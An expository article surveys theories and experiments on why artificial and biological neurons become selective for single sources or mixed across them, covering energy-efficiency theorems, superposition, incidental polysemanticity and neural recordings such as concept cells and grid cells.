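Whittington and colleagues tested the theory on networks with 188 hidden neurons. The networks received rotated mixtures of six independent sources and had to predict other mixtures of the same six. Training penalised negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. The hidden neurons became selective for single sources under all three penalties, but kept responding to mixtures of sources if any one penalty was removed. Autoencoders that compressed 50 mixtures of six sources into ten latents gave the same result.

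In deeper networks, neurons became selective only in layers where the sources were easy to read out. When the inputs were plain mixtures of the sources, all five hidden layers had selective neurons. When each input was cubed first, neurons in the early layers mixed sources, and only the later layers became selective. This makes sense if the early layers have to undo the cubing before any neuron can be a linear function of one source.

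The image tests used variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few noisy numbers, called latents, and rebuild it from them. Their standard loss already limits the size of the latents, so the researchers added only nonnegativity and a penalty on the decoder's weights. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six known sources, stronger weight penalties made the latents more selective. Selectivity scores were generally higher than those of the β-VAE, a common method that pushes the latents towards independence. Results were similar on a second dataset, dSprites, where the most selective β-VAEs rebuilt the images badly because they had stopped using some latents. One of the high-scoring constrained models had also dropped a latent.

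### Why a sparsity penalty did not help

A ReLU makes activity nonnegative, but it also sets many activations to zero, so sparsity rather than nonnegativity might have caused the selectivity. Whittington and colleagues checked this by penalising absolute activity in the six-source task. The neurons stayed mixed at every penalty strength they tried, and penalising absolute weights didn't unmix them either.

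In the two-source example, suppose activity may be negative, so that no baselines are needed. With one neuron per source, the absolute activations add up to 1 on average. After a 45-degree rotation they add up to 0.94, so the penalty is slightly lower for mixed neurons. The same rotation raised the total from 1 to 1.41 in the earlier example with French and dogs because the features there were sparse, with only one present. If each source is exactly zero on some inputs, using one neuron per source gives the lower total unless each source is present on more than about 88% of inputs.

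A further experiment is consistent with this. When an autoencoder had to represent six categories, with exactly one present at a time, the sparsity penalty did produce selective neurons.

The argument also assumes that activity can be negative. If we also require activity to be nonnegative, each neuron's average activity equals its baseline. These averages sum to 2 for the separate code and 2.83 for the rotated one, so a penalty on absolute activity favours separate neurons even for dense sources. The argument rules out using sparsity as a substitute for nonnegativity.

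### The proof needed a linear code

The second theorem was wrong as published in 2023. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error, and a corrected version now states that the activity must be a linear function of the sources, plus a baseline. Without that assumption the theorem is false, as a counterexample with two sources and four neurons shows. Let

$$u=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2},$$

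and let the neurons' activities be $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$. All four neurons are mixed. Subtracting the second activity from the first gives $u$, and the other two give $v$ in the same way, so a linear readout can still recover both sources. No neuron needs a baseline. For sources spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, this code uses $\tfrac23$ of a unit of energy. The best linear code with the same total of squared readout weights uses $\tfrac43$.

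Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with those readout weights can use less than $\tfrac23$. But a code with the activities $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s_1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s_2)$ uses $\tfrac23$ too, with the same readout weights, and each of its neurons depends on only one source. So in this example mixed and selective codes use equal energy, because the baselines that made mixing use more energy are gone.

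The ReLU networks in the experiments still became selective. This is evidence that saving energy can make neurons selective, but the theorem doesn't explain the result, and something about training may have favoured the selective solutions.

### The range of the sources matters more than their independence

In the proof, independence made the sources uncorrelated, so that their variances add, and guaranteed that all the sources could reach their lowest values together. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaced independence with an exact condition that applies to any finite dataset.

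Suppose the two sources are still uncorrelated and still range from $-1$ to $1$, but are never both very low at once. If the lowest value of $s_1+s_2$ in the data is $-1.2$, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2. The square of that baseline is 1.44, which is less than the total of 2 for two separate neurons with baselines of 1 each.

| Lowest value of $s_1+s_2$ | Squared baselines, separate neurons | Squared baseline, mixed neuron |
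|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 2 | 4 |
| $-1.41$ | 2 | 2 |
| $-1.2$ | 2 | 1.44 |

The two codes use equal energy at the line $s_1+s_2=-1.41$, which cuts off only about 4% of the square of possible values, so a small gap in one corner is enough to change which code is best.

For the general condition, shift each source so that its mean is zero, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code is modular if and only if

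$$\Bigl(\min_{\text{data}}\sum_j w_j s_j\Bigr)^2+\sum_{j\neq l}w_jw_l\,\langle s_js_l\rangle\;>\;\sum_j w_j^2\Bigl(\min_{\text{data}} s_j\Bigr)^2$$

for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more sources. The first term is the mixed neuron's squared baseline, and the right-hand side is the total for separate neurons. The middle term adjusts for correlations, because a neuron that responds to the difference between two similar sources varies less and so uses less energy.

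The condition doesn't depend on the strength of the weight penalty. For a given strength of encoding, the weights are smallest when the sources' directions are perpendicular, as they are in any modular code, so only the activity penalty can favour mixing.

For two uncorrelated sources whose lowest values are both $-1$, the condition can be shown on a plot where each input is a point $(s_1,s_2)$. The best code is modular if a rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose the circle of radius 1 around the origin. If the sources are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse.

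Sources can therefore be strongly dependent and still get separate neurons. Suppose that all four corners of the square occur in the data but the sources usually agree, with an average product $c$. The neuron most likely to save energy by mixing responds to $s_1-s_2$. Compared with using separate neurons, this lowers the variance by $2c$ but raises the squared baseline by 2. Because the sources sometimes disagree, $c$ is below 1, so mixing never saves energy.

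Zero correlation doesn't guarantee separate neurons. The signals $\cos t$ and $\cos 2t$ are uncorrelated over time, but whenever the first is at its lowest, the second is at its highest. A neuron that responds to $\cos t+0.2\cos 2t$ therefore never falls below $-0.8$ before the baseline is added, so it needs a baseline of 0.8, which uses $0.8^2=0.64$ units of energy. Separate neurons for $\cos t$ and $0.2\cos 2t$ would need baselines of 1 and 0.2, which use $1+0.04=1.04$ units.

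The result holds partly for other activity penalties. When every combination of extreme values occurs, separate neurons are best if the penalty is activity raised to any power above 1. If the penalty is absolute activity, the proof shows only that separate neurons are at least as good as mixed ones.

### Testing the range condition

Dorrell and colleagues built two datasets that differed by a single point. The optimised linear network was modular when the data included that point and enclosed the ellipse. Removing the point left part of the ellipse outside the data, and some neurons became mixed. Across many other datasets, the condition correctly predicted which networks would be modular, but a measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not.

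The exact condition covers linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested whether the general idea also held for a nonlinear one with 25 ReLU neurons. Given an image with one lit pixel, the network was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all 81 combinations of region and position occurred, each neuron represented either region or position. Removing several combinations from one corner of the 9-by-9 grid of combinations produced neurons that represented both, although removing only one did not. Removing combinations along the diagonals had little effect. Showing some combinations more often than others made region and position dependent, but it caused less mixing than removing corner combinations did at the same level of dependence.

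An autoencoder with three sources behaved similarly, and so did a model of realistic images with six sources. The image model restricted each latent to ten possible values and penalised large weights instead of activity, so limiting precision may have a similar effect to limiting activity.

In recurrent networks, which carry their activity forward in time, the theory predicts separate neurons for two rhythms unless one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other. Dorrell and colleagues proved this for linear networks when the ratio is a whole number or irrational. For other ratios, their proof covers only mixed neurons that combine the two rhythms with one particular timing between them. Trained linear and ReLU networks both matched the prediction. Dorrell and colleagues also used the range condition to explain why rewards change the brain's grid cells, which map an animal's position,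 in some recordings but not others.

One rare input can decide what a neuron responds to, because the theory requires perfect recovery of every input, however rare. In a further test, the data consisted of the four corners of a square, one of which made up only 1% of the inputs. With a heavy penalty on reconstruction errors, the network was modular. With a lighter penalty, it reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the sources. So in a network that may make errors, combinations of extreme values favor modularity only if they are common enough to be worth representing.

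### When the sources arrive mixed

Both theories assume that the sources affect the data along perpendicular directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) removes this assumption. Its data are $x=As$, where the columns of $A$ need not be perpendicular, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. The network must again rebuild $x$ from nonnegative neurons while keeping its squared activity and weights small.

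If two sources overlap, pushing the data in similar directions, one neuron can carry what they have in common. This allows smaller readout weights, so the weight penalty favours mixing. The range condition keeps the same form, but the ellipse now depends on $A$ and on the strength $\lambda$ of the weight penalty relative to the activity penalty. If the data enclose the new ellipse and touch it only at its extreme points along the source axes, every optimal network recovers the sources, with one source per neuron. Otherwise, some optimal network has neurons that mix sources.

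For two independent sources spread evenly over the square, with directions of length 1 and a dot product of $c$, the condition works out to

$$|c|\left(\frac43+\frac{2\lambda}{1-c^2}\right)<1 .$$

When $\lambda$ is very small, the best code is modular for overlaps up to 0.75, but at $\lambda=1$ the limit is about 0.28. So even independent sources with a full range can end up in mixed neurons if they lie along similar directions in the data. Overlap can also make a modular code the best choice, because if a missing corner favours mixing the sources with one sign and the overlap favours the other, the two effects can cancel.

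The proof works by optimising the dot products between the layer's responses to different inputs, instead of the responses themselves. This makes the problem convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. The method normally needs more neurons than inputs in the dataset, but for recovering sources it only needs more neurons than sources.

### When is the best set of neurons unique?

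Rotating a layer's responses doesn't change the dot products between them, so the dot products don't determine what individual neurons do. Requiring activity to be nonnegative can remove this ambiguity. If each neuron sometimes fires while all the others are silent, any rotation except a reordering of the neurons would make some activity negative. For example, if two neurons produce the responses $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a small rotation gives one of these responses a negative entry. But if the only responses are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, a small rotation keeps every entry positive, so two equally good networks could have neurons that respond differently.

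*Convex Efficient Coding* proves a more general version, in which neurons don't have to fire alone as long as their joint responses are spread widely enough. In simulations, two neurons that each preferred one position on a line were unique when those positions were far apart, but when the positions were close together, rotating their responses gave two neurons with different preferences and the same dot products.

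The theorem gives some support to the common practice of studying neurons one at a time, because it shows when another optimal network would contain the same neurons. But a unique neuron can still be mixed. The theorem's condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that fails it may still have unique neurons.

### One neuron or two for each source?

The counterexample to the 2023 theorem saved energy by giving two neurons opposite halves of a signal. The retina does this too, with ON cells that respond to increases in light and OFF cells that respond to decreases. *Convex Efficient Coding* works out when such a split saves energy for a single source $I$ that is never negative, if the neurons can be nonlinear but the readout is linear.

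A neuron whose squared activity would average $E$ at a gain of 1 costs $2\sqrt{\lambda E}$, once its gain is set to balance activity against readout weights. With one neuron, $E=\langle I^2\rangle$. Now let the ON neuron stay silent below a small value $b$, and add an OFF neuron that fires when $I=0$. The OFF neuron costs $2\sqrt\lambda\,b\sqrt{P(I=0)}$, and the ON neuron saves about $2\sqrt\lambda\,b\,\langle I\rangle/\sqrt{\langle I^2\rangle}$. One neuron is therefore better when

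$$P(I=0)>\frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle}.$$

If a feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when present, like those in the toy model of superposition, this means it must be present on fewer than four sevenths (about 57%) of inputs. Dense signals should be encoded by ON and OFF neurons, and sparse signals by a single neuron. This fits the common view that the retina uses a dense code and the cortex uses a sparse one.

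The threshold also suggests when selective and mixed neurons differ in energy. Suppose two sparse features are never negative. Two selective neurons can represent them directly, with squared readout weights that add up to 2. The rotated code needs one neuron for $u$, which is never negative, but two for $v$, which can have either sign. It uses the same activity, but its squared readout weights add up to 3, so the weight penalty is lower for the selective neurons. This comparison covers only one competing code, and the theorem about splitting covers only one source.

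### These results assume neurons to spare

The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues fixes only the total variance, so a layer could satisfy it by encoding a single source. Their later conditions for selectivity require a linear readout to recover every source, which takes at least as many neurons as sources. The experiments also used many more neurons than sources, with 188 neurons for six sources and 25 for two. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends its condition to readouts that make errors, but still requires more neurons than sources. A network has to use superposition in the opposite case, when it must represent more features than it has neurons.

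Saving energy is a weak reason to separate rare features, even when there are enough neurons to do so. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Two selective neurons have a combined average squared activity of 0.1, and a single neuron that responds to the sum of the features has 0.105. Mixing raises the energy by only 5%, compared with 75% for the dense sources at the start, because both selective neurons are usually silent and neither code needs a baseline.

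When there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own, how much features should share neurons depends partly on how much energy an extra neuron would use. None of these models includes that energy.

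## What if both neurons and activity are costly?

The toy model of superposition limits only the number of neurons, and the models in which saving energy separates the sources penalize only activity. Brains need energy for both. The calculation below adds up the energy used by neurons and by activity in a few simple codes to show how the two interact. It is an illustration, not a published result, and a code it leaves out may use less energy than any of them.

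### A combined cost for two features

Suppose two independent features each equal 1 on a fraction $p=0.05$ of inputs and 0 otherwise. The total cost of a code with $m$ neurons is

$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_i(f_i-\hat f_i)^2+\mu\,\mathbb{E}\sum_k h_k^2+c\,m .$$

The first term is the error, $\mu$ sets the penalty on activity, and $c$ is the fixed penalty for each neuron. Each feature has its own readout, which applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the activities plus a constant. Every feature direction has length 1, so a code can't save energy just by shrinking its activity.

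With one neuron per feature, there is no error. A single neuron can encode $f_1-f_2$, as in the toy model, but the error is $2p^2$ because the features cancel when both are present. If activity can't be negative, this neuron needs a baseline of 1, so its activity is $h=1+f_1-f_2$ and the readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h)$. The last two codes drop one or both features, and the readouts for dropped features are always 0.

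| Code | Error | Mean squared activity | Total cost at $p=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate neurons | 0 | $2p$ | $2c+0.1\mu$ |
| One shared neuron, any sign | $2p^2$ | $2p(1-p)$ | $c+0.005+0.095\mu$ |
| One shared neuron, nonnegative | $2p^2$ | $1+2p(1-p)$ | $c+0.005+1.095\mu$ |
| One neuron, one feature dropped | $p$ | $p$ | $c+0.05+0.05\mu$ |
| No neurons | $2p$ | 0 | $0.1$ |

If activity can be positive or negative, sharing a neuron has a lower total cost than using separate neurons when $c$ is above $0.005(1-\mu)$. At $\mu=0.01$ this threshold is 0.00495, compared with 0.005 when activity has no cost. The activity cost slightly favours sharing because the shared neuron is inactive when both features are present.

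If activity must be nonnegative, the limit is $0.005+0.995\mu$. At $\mu=0.01$ that is about 0.015, three times as high. At $\mu=0.1$, sharing isn't the best choice at any neuron cost, because the shared neuron has a total cost of $c+0.1145$, compared with $c+0.055$ for dropping one feature and 0.1 for having no neurons. So in this example the fixed cost makes sharing more favourable, and the activity cost makes it less favourable only when activity can't be negative.

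The baseline uses a lot of energy because the neuron has to fire when neither feature is present, which is true of about 90% of inputs. This is unavoidable because each readout can only rise or only fall as the neuron's activity increases, so the activity for "neither" has to lie between the activities for "first only" and "second only". A neuron that responds to $f_1+f_2$ needs no baseline, but the readouts can't distinguish the two features. The error is 0.0475, only slightly lower than the error from dropping a feature.

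A baseline is even harder to justify for rarer features, because it uses energy on nearly every input, while representing a feature reduces the error only on the few inputs that contain it. In this example, the nonnegative shared neuron is not the best choice at any fixed cost once $\mu$ is above about 0.043. For smaller $p$, that cutoff is close to $p$.

A more powerful readout would change these numbers. The activity $f_1+2f_2$ has a different value for each of the four combinations of features, so an extra layer of ReLU neurons can recover both features from it exactly. Its mean square is 0.26, so at $\mu=0.01$ sharing would be better whenever $c$ is above 0.0016. But this comparison doesn't count the extra neurons in the readout.

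### Sharing without a baseline

Nonnegative neurons can share features without a baseline if each feature uses more than one neuron. Four neurons form six different pairs, so we can give each of six features its own pair, with an activity of $1/\sqrt2$ in both neurons. The readout for the feature on neurons $j$ and $k$ is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\sqrt2\,(h_j+h_k)-1\bigr).$$

When one feature is present, its own readout gives 1 and the other five give 0. The squared activity is 1, the same as with a separate neuron.

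When two features are present, the squared errors of the readouts add up to 4. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, sharing gives an average error of about 0.006, compared with 0.02 for keeping four features and dropping two. Sharing is then better than using six separate neurons if $c$ is above about 0.003, and the activity cost hardly affects this threshold. If each feature occurs on 5% of inputs, sharing gives an error of about 0.16, and dropping two features is better.

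The two-feature example therefore overstates how much nonnegativity and an activity cost discourage sharing. Together they discourage two features from using one neuron with opposite signs, but they do much less to discourage overlapping patterns of several neurons, like those in the network that learned 100 functions with 50 neurons under the fourth-power loss.

### What metabolic cost does to the neuron axes

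Elhage and colleagues discuss a case close to $c=0$, but for computation instead of energy. They imagine a model that uses computation only for active neurons. Such a model could split any polysemantic neuron into dedicated ones without using more computation, except where interference was already doing harm, so superposition would probably not be optimal. In their preliminary comparisons, superposition reduced the loss less per activation than dedicated neurons did, though it approached them asymptotically. Similarly, in the table, when $c=0$, the cost of a shared neuron of either sign is $2p^2(1-\mu)$ higher than that of separate neurons, a difference that becomes negligible compared with $p$ as features become rarer. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each input, are a step towards this case.

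Elhage and colleagues mention the brain's metabolic costs for a different reason. Neuroscientists often suppose that these costs give the brain a privileged basis, and so a sparse code. Elhage and colleagues would expect this if energy use rises linearly with the firing rate, or more slowly.

Whether energy use that is linear in firing rate is enough depends on what the code has to keep constant. Suppose a neuron firing at rate $r$ uses energy $r^a$, and we spread one feature evenly over $k$ neurons.

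- If the sum of squared rates must stay at 1, each neuron fires at $1/\sqrt k$ and the total energy is $k^{1-a/2}$. Using a single neuron is cheapest for any $a$ below 2, including the linear case.
- If the sum of the rates must stay at 1, each neuron fires at $1/k$ and the total energy is $k^{1-a}$. Using a single neuron is then cheapest only for $a$ below 1, and a linear cost has no preference.

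The first condition is appropriate when every neuron adds independent noise of a fixed size, because the precision of the best linear readout then depends on the sum of squares. The second is appropriate when spikes arrive at random and precision depends on their total number. Energy budgets for the brain assign a fixed amount of ATP to each spike, so energy use is roughly linear in the number of spikes. The type of noise could therefore determine whether saving energy favours the neuron axes at all.

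Even a cost that does favour them only determines which rotation of a code is best, not how many features share a neuron. In the two-feature example, a linear activity cost gives nearly the same results as the squared one, with average activities of 0.1 for separate neurons, 0.095 for a shared neuron whose activity can take either sign, and 1 for a shared neuron whose activity must be nonnegative.

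The fixed cost can also vary within a brain. Elhage and colleagues describe a hypothesis that brain areas compute with sparse codes but compress them to send to other areas along a small number of axons. The calculation agrees qualitatively, since a high fixed cost per axon would favour sharing axons. Elhage and colleagues add that their networks could compute with features in superposition, so a brain area might not need to decompress a message fully before using it.

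### Experiments that change one cost at a time

There seems to be no published toy model that penalizes both neurons and activity and varies the two penalties together, though several come close. Guo and colleagues varied the width of the toy model, but trained it on reconstruction error alone. Elhage and colleagues report that a penalty on absolute activations easily removes superposition from their toy models, but raises the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some level of importance. This makes sense in a layer of fixed width, because features that stop sharing neurons have no spare ones to move to.

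Another of their experiments had nonnegative neurons but no activity cost. They trained 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, with some features more important than others. When the features were present on every input, or on 30% of them, each neuron represented one feature. At 10% a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. Nonnegativity also makes no difference in the cost formulas when $\mu=0$.

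*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders that must limit both activity and reconstruction error. It argues that these two requirements together produce polysemantic latents, and that the cause is how often features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. In the two-feature calculation, joint occurrence made sharing worse, but a sparse autoencoder can give a frequent combination its own latent, which reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

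*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied the number of neurons and the strength of an activity penalty in separate experiments. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic. A network trained without the penalty but with negative initial biases was about as monosemantic as the best penalised network and performed at least as well.

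### Does training find the cheapest code?

Gradient descent starts from random weights and lowers the loss step by step, so it can stop at a code that isn't the most energy-efficient. This can happen even with two features and one neuron. In his comment on Elhage and colleagues' work, Tom McGrath found combinations of sparsity and importance for which the loss has two separate minima. Near a phase boundary, gradient descent can reach the better minimum from considerably fewer starting points than the worse one.

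Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that chance can make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how this happens in a variant of the toy model. The network has $d$ features, at least as many neurons, tied weights and no biases. Exactly one feature is present on each training input. If it is feature $i$, the activation vector equals the feature's direction $w_i$, whose entries can have either sign. The loss is

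$$L=\sum_i\Bigl[\bigl(1-\|w_i\|^2\bigr)^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\langle w_i,w_j\rangle\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_k|w_{ik}|\Bigr].$$

The first term pushes every direction towards length 1, the second penalises positive overlaps, and the third penalises absolute activity. Training then proceeds in three stages:

1. At the start, each feature has small random weights on all the neurons. One of these weights happens to be the largest.
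2. The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero weights at the same rate. Leaving out interference and constant factors, $|w_{ik}|$ changes at the rate $(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,|w_{ik}|-\lambda$. Weights above $\lambda/(1-\|w_i\|^2)$ therefore grow, and weights below it shrink.
3. As the direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights, until only one is left.

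For example, if a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and $\lambda=0.076$, the threshold is 0.2, so only the smallest weight shrinks. Once the other two have reached 0.8 and 0.5, the threshold is about 0.69, so the smaller of the two shrinks as well. The whole process takes time of order $1/\lambda$.

Two features may end up with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of the weights quickly falls to zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the features' negative overlap, so nothing pushes them apart and the neuron represents both.

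### Why spare neurons don't prevent collisions

The chance that two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron is $1/m$, and in half of these cases the signs are opposite. With about $d^2/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

$$\frac{d^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks over this range of widths and found that the formula, including its factor of $\tfrac14$, fitted fairly well. A layer would need 16,384 neurons to reduce the expected number of polysemantic ones to one, although 256 are enough to give each feature its own.

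In this model, shared and separate neurons give exactly the same loss, because the features never occur together and so never cancel each other out. Training therefore does not miss a code with lower loss. A reader commenting on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that this assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

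With joint occurrence, separate neurons would give a lower total loss than a shared one, but the penalty could still keep the features together. Suppose two rare features already share a neuron, with opposite signs, and another neuron is unused. Giving one of the features a small weight $\varepsilon$ on the unused neuron changes the error in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, because weights of $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ have the same effect. It raises the penalty in proportion to $|\varepsilon|$, which outweighs the change in error when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Gradient descent therefore can't begin to separate the features. If joint occurrence prevents collisions, it must do so earlier in training, while the weights are still spread over many neurons.

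The penalty also makes individual neurons meaningful in this model, because without it the loss would be the same for any rotation of the hidden layer. Noise can have a similar effect, and Lecomte and colleagues list it as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training networks to handle random noise adds three implicit terms to the loss, which make neurons fire sparsely. Adding independent Gaussian noise of equal size to every neuron wouldn't work in the toy model, though, because the noise has the same distribution after any rotation of the linear hidden layer, so it can't favour the neuron axes.

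A hidden layer of ReLU neurons couldn't use opposite signs without a baseline. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features could still share a neuron harmlessly if they never occurred in the same context and the rest of the layer identified the context. Ivanov and colleagues use the similar term "incidental interference" for features that share dimensions because they rarely occur together. They regard this sharing as a way to save space, whereas sharing in Lecomte's model saves nothing.

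If chance causes the sharing, changing the course of training might undo it. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and continuing to train, so that each copy might end up with one feature. As with collisions, if two features each settle on one of the two copies independently and at random, they would separate about half the time, so the procedure might need several attempts.

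### Are there simply more ways to share?

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) give a different reason why training might not find a solution that uses separate neurons. They trained a network with 16 yes-or-no inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. It had to output "true" if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were "yes". One neuron per pair would have been enough, leaving eight neurons unused.

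The trained network instead detected each pair with several neurons. Six neurons detected one pair, four detected another, and two of these neurons detected both. One neuron responded to four different pairs. The network could still tell the pairs apart because two inputs from different pairs activated fewer neurons in common than two inputs from the same pair. Other neurons, with negative output weights, responded when an input was present without its partner.

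Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them, and so probably more local minima. With 16 neurons, there are about $5\times10^8$ ways to give each of eight pairs its own neuron, and about $10^{26}$ ways to give each pair a set of four. At least two of the sets of four always overlap, because eight separate sets would need 32 neurons. Even if each pair used a single neuron chosen at random, there would be an 88% chance that at least two pairs chose the same one.

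They offer this as a hypothesis and say it needs more evidence or a proof. Counting codes isn't enough to establish it, since many of the overlapping codes would work badly, and a few good minima could still attract most starting points. The overlapping codes might also have a lower loss, because spreading a signal over several neurons makes it less sensitive to interference on any one of them. The network's loss did not penalize activity or the use of more neurons, so it did not directly favor one neuron per pair.

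Their larger experiments show that polysemantic neurons don't necessarily increase what a layer can compute. They trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons to detect combinations of four inputs. These networks also used overlapping codes, but they began making errors at about the point where the combinations outnumbered the neurons. The networks could learn many more combinations when each combination had two inputs.

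## Do brains settle on selective or mixed neurons?

Brains use energy both to maintain neurons and to fire spikes, so neural recordings can test whether these energy demands lead each neuron to represent a single thing. The evidence appears mixed at first, because some neurons respond to one person or one variable while others respond to combinations.

### Neurons for one person or one place

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. One neuron fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but hardly at all for other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry, even when she wore a mask, and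 to her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

The team first showed each patient roughly 90 pictures, then several new pictures of whatever had excited a neuron. They measured selectivity by how well a unit's spike count separated pictures of that person or thing from all the others, compared with random groupings of the pictures. Of 993 units (single neurons, or small clusters of neurons whose signals the electrode couldn't separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object.

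A hundred pictures are too few to show that a neuron has only one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to 50 unrelated concepts out of the 10,000 that a person knows, and we test it with 100 concepts chosen at random. The probability that it responds to none is $0.995^{100}\approx0.61$, and the probability that it responds to exactly one is 0.30. So of the neurons like this that respond during the test, 77% respond to only one concept, although each would respond to 50 if we tested them all. Stephen Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated from similar recordings that these neurons respond to about 0.5% of stimuli, the same fraction as in this example. Electrodes also miss neurons that stay silent during the test, and the researchers favoured pictures that the patients would know. Concept cells are therefore good evidence for activation sparsity, but much weaker evidence for monosemantic neurons.

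Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex next to the hippocampus, are selective for the animal's position. Each one fires at places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Researchers usually identify grid cells by checking whether the autocorrelation of a cell's firing map matches itself after a rotation of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150. This test measures how regular the lattice is, so a cell can pass even if its firing also depends on something else, such as the animal's speed.

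*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* explains grid cells as a way to save energy. Whittington and colleagues modelled a rodent that has to know where it is and find its way to objects. If the objects move between contexts, the animal's position in the room varies independently of its position relative to an object. Networks with nonnegative, energy-efficient neurons then developed two separate populations. One resembled grid cells and the other object-vector cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object.

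Measurements can also make neurons look more mixed than they are. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. When they analysed the network as if they knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both known objects. Dorrell and colleagues still expect that many entorhinal neurons with mixed responses really are mixed, including some that combine position with velocity to update the animal's sense of where it is.

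### Mixing allows more classifications

The best-known case for mixed neurons comes from the prefrontal cortex, which helps animals follow rules and plan. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Four pictures gave 12 possible sequences, and two ways of testing memory brought the total to 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of picture, order and test.

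Their argument for mixing depends on dimensionality, the number of independent directions that the average responses to the conditions span. Two yes-or-no variables, for example, give four conditions. With one neuron per variable, the four responses are the corners of a square. A thresholded weighted sum can label these corners "yes" or "no" in 14 of the 16 possible ways. The exceptions are "the variables agree" and "the variables differ". The first of these also made the exchanged code for cats and dogs hard to read. Adding a neuron that fires only when both variables are true lifts one corner out of the plane, which makes all 16 labellings possible. A neuron that added the two variables would leave the corners in a plane, so the mixing has to be nonlinear.

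The difference is much larger with 24 conditions. Neurons that each respond to only the first picture, the second picture or the type of test can span at most $3+3+1=7$ dimensions around the average response. A formula by Thomas Cover limits the number of ways that a thresholded sum can label $c$ points in $n$ dimensions:

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{c-1}{k}.$$

For $c=24$ and $n=7$ this is about 780,000, or 5% of the 16.8 million possible labellings. With 23 dimensions, every labelling is possible.

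Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded activity had high dimensionality, and they could still decode each aspect of the task after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it. When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, although the researchers could decode the pictures about as well as on correct trials. This suggests that the monkeys used the combinations, but the evidence is correlational, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the errors and the collapse.

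Later recordings showed less mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas, though more in the prefrontal cortex. High dimensionality may therefore depend on the task or the training, and we can't assume it for the prefrontal cortex in general.

### Mixed neurons can also save spikes

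Mixing can be efficient even when a task doesn't require classifying combinations of features. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston et al., 2020) compared codes that used the same number of spikes and found that mixed populations produced far fewer decoding errors.

Suppose two features can each take ten values. A selective code needs 20 neurons, one for each value of each feature, and two of them fire once for each stimulus. A fully mixed code needs 100 neurons, one for each combination of values, and one of them fires twice. Both codes use two spikes per stimulus. If two stimuli differ in one feature, the squared distance between their responses is 2 in the selective code and 8 in the mixed code, so noise of a fixed size is less likely to make one look like the other in the mixed code. But the mixed code needs five times as many neurons, and a single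 error can get both features wrong.

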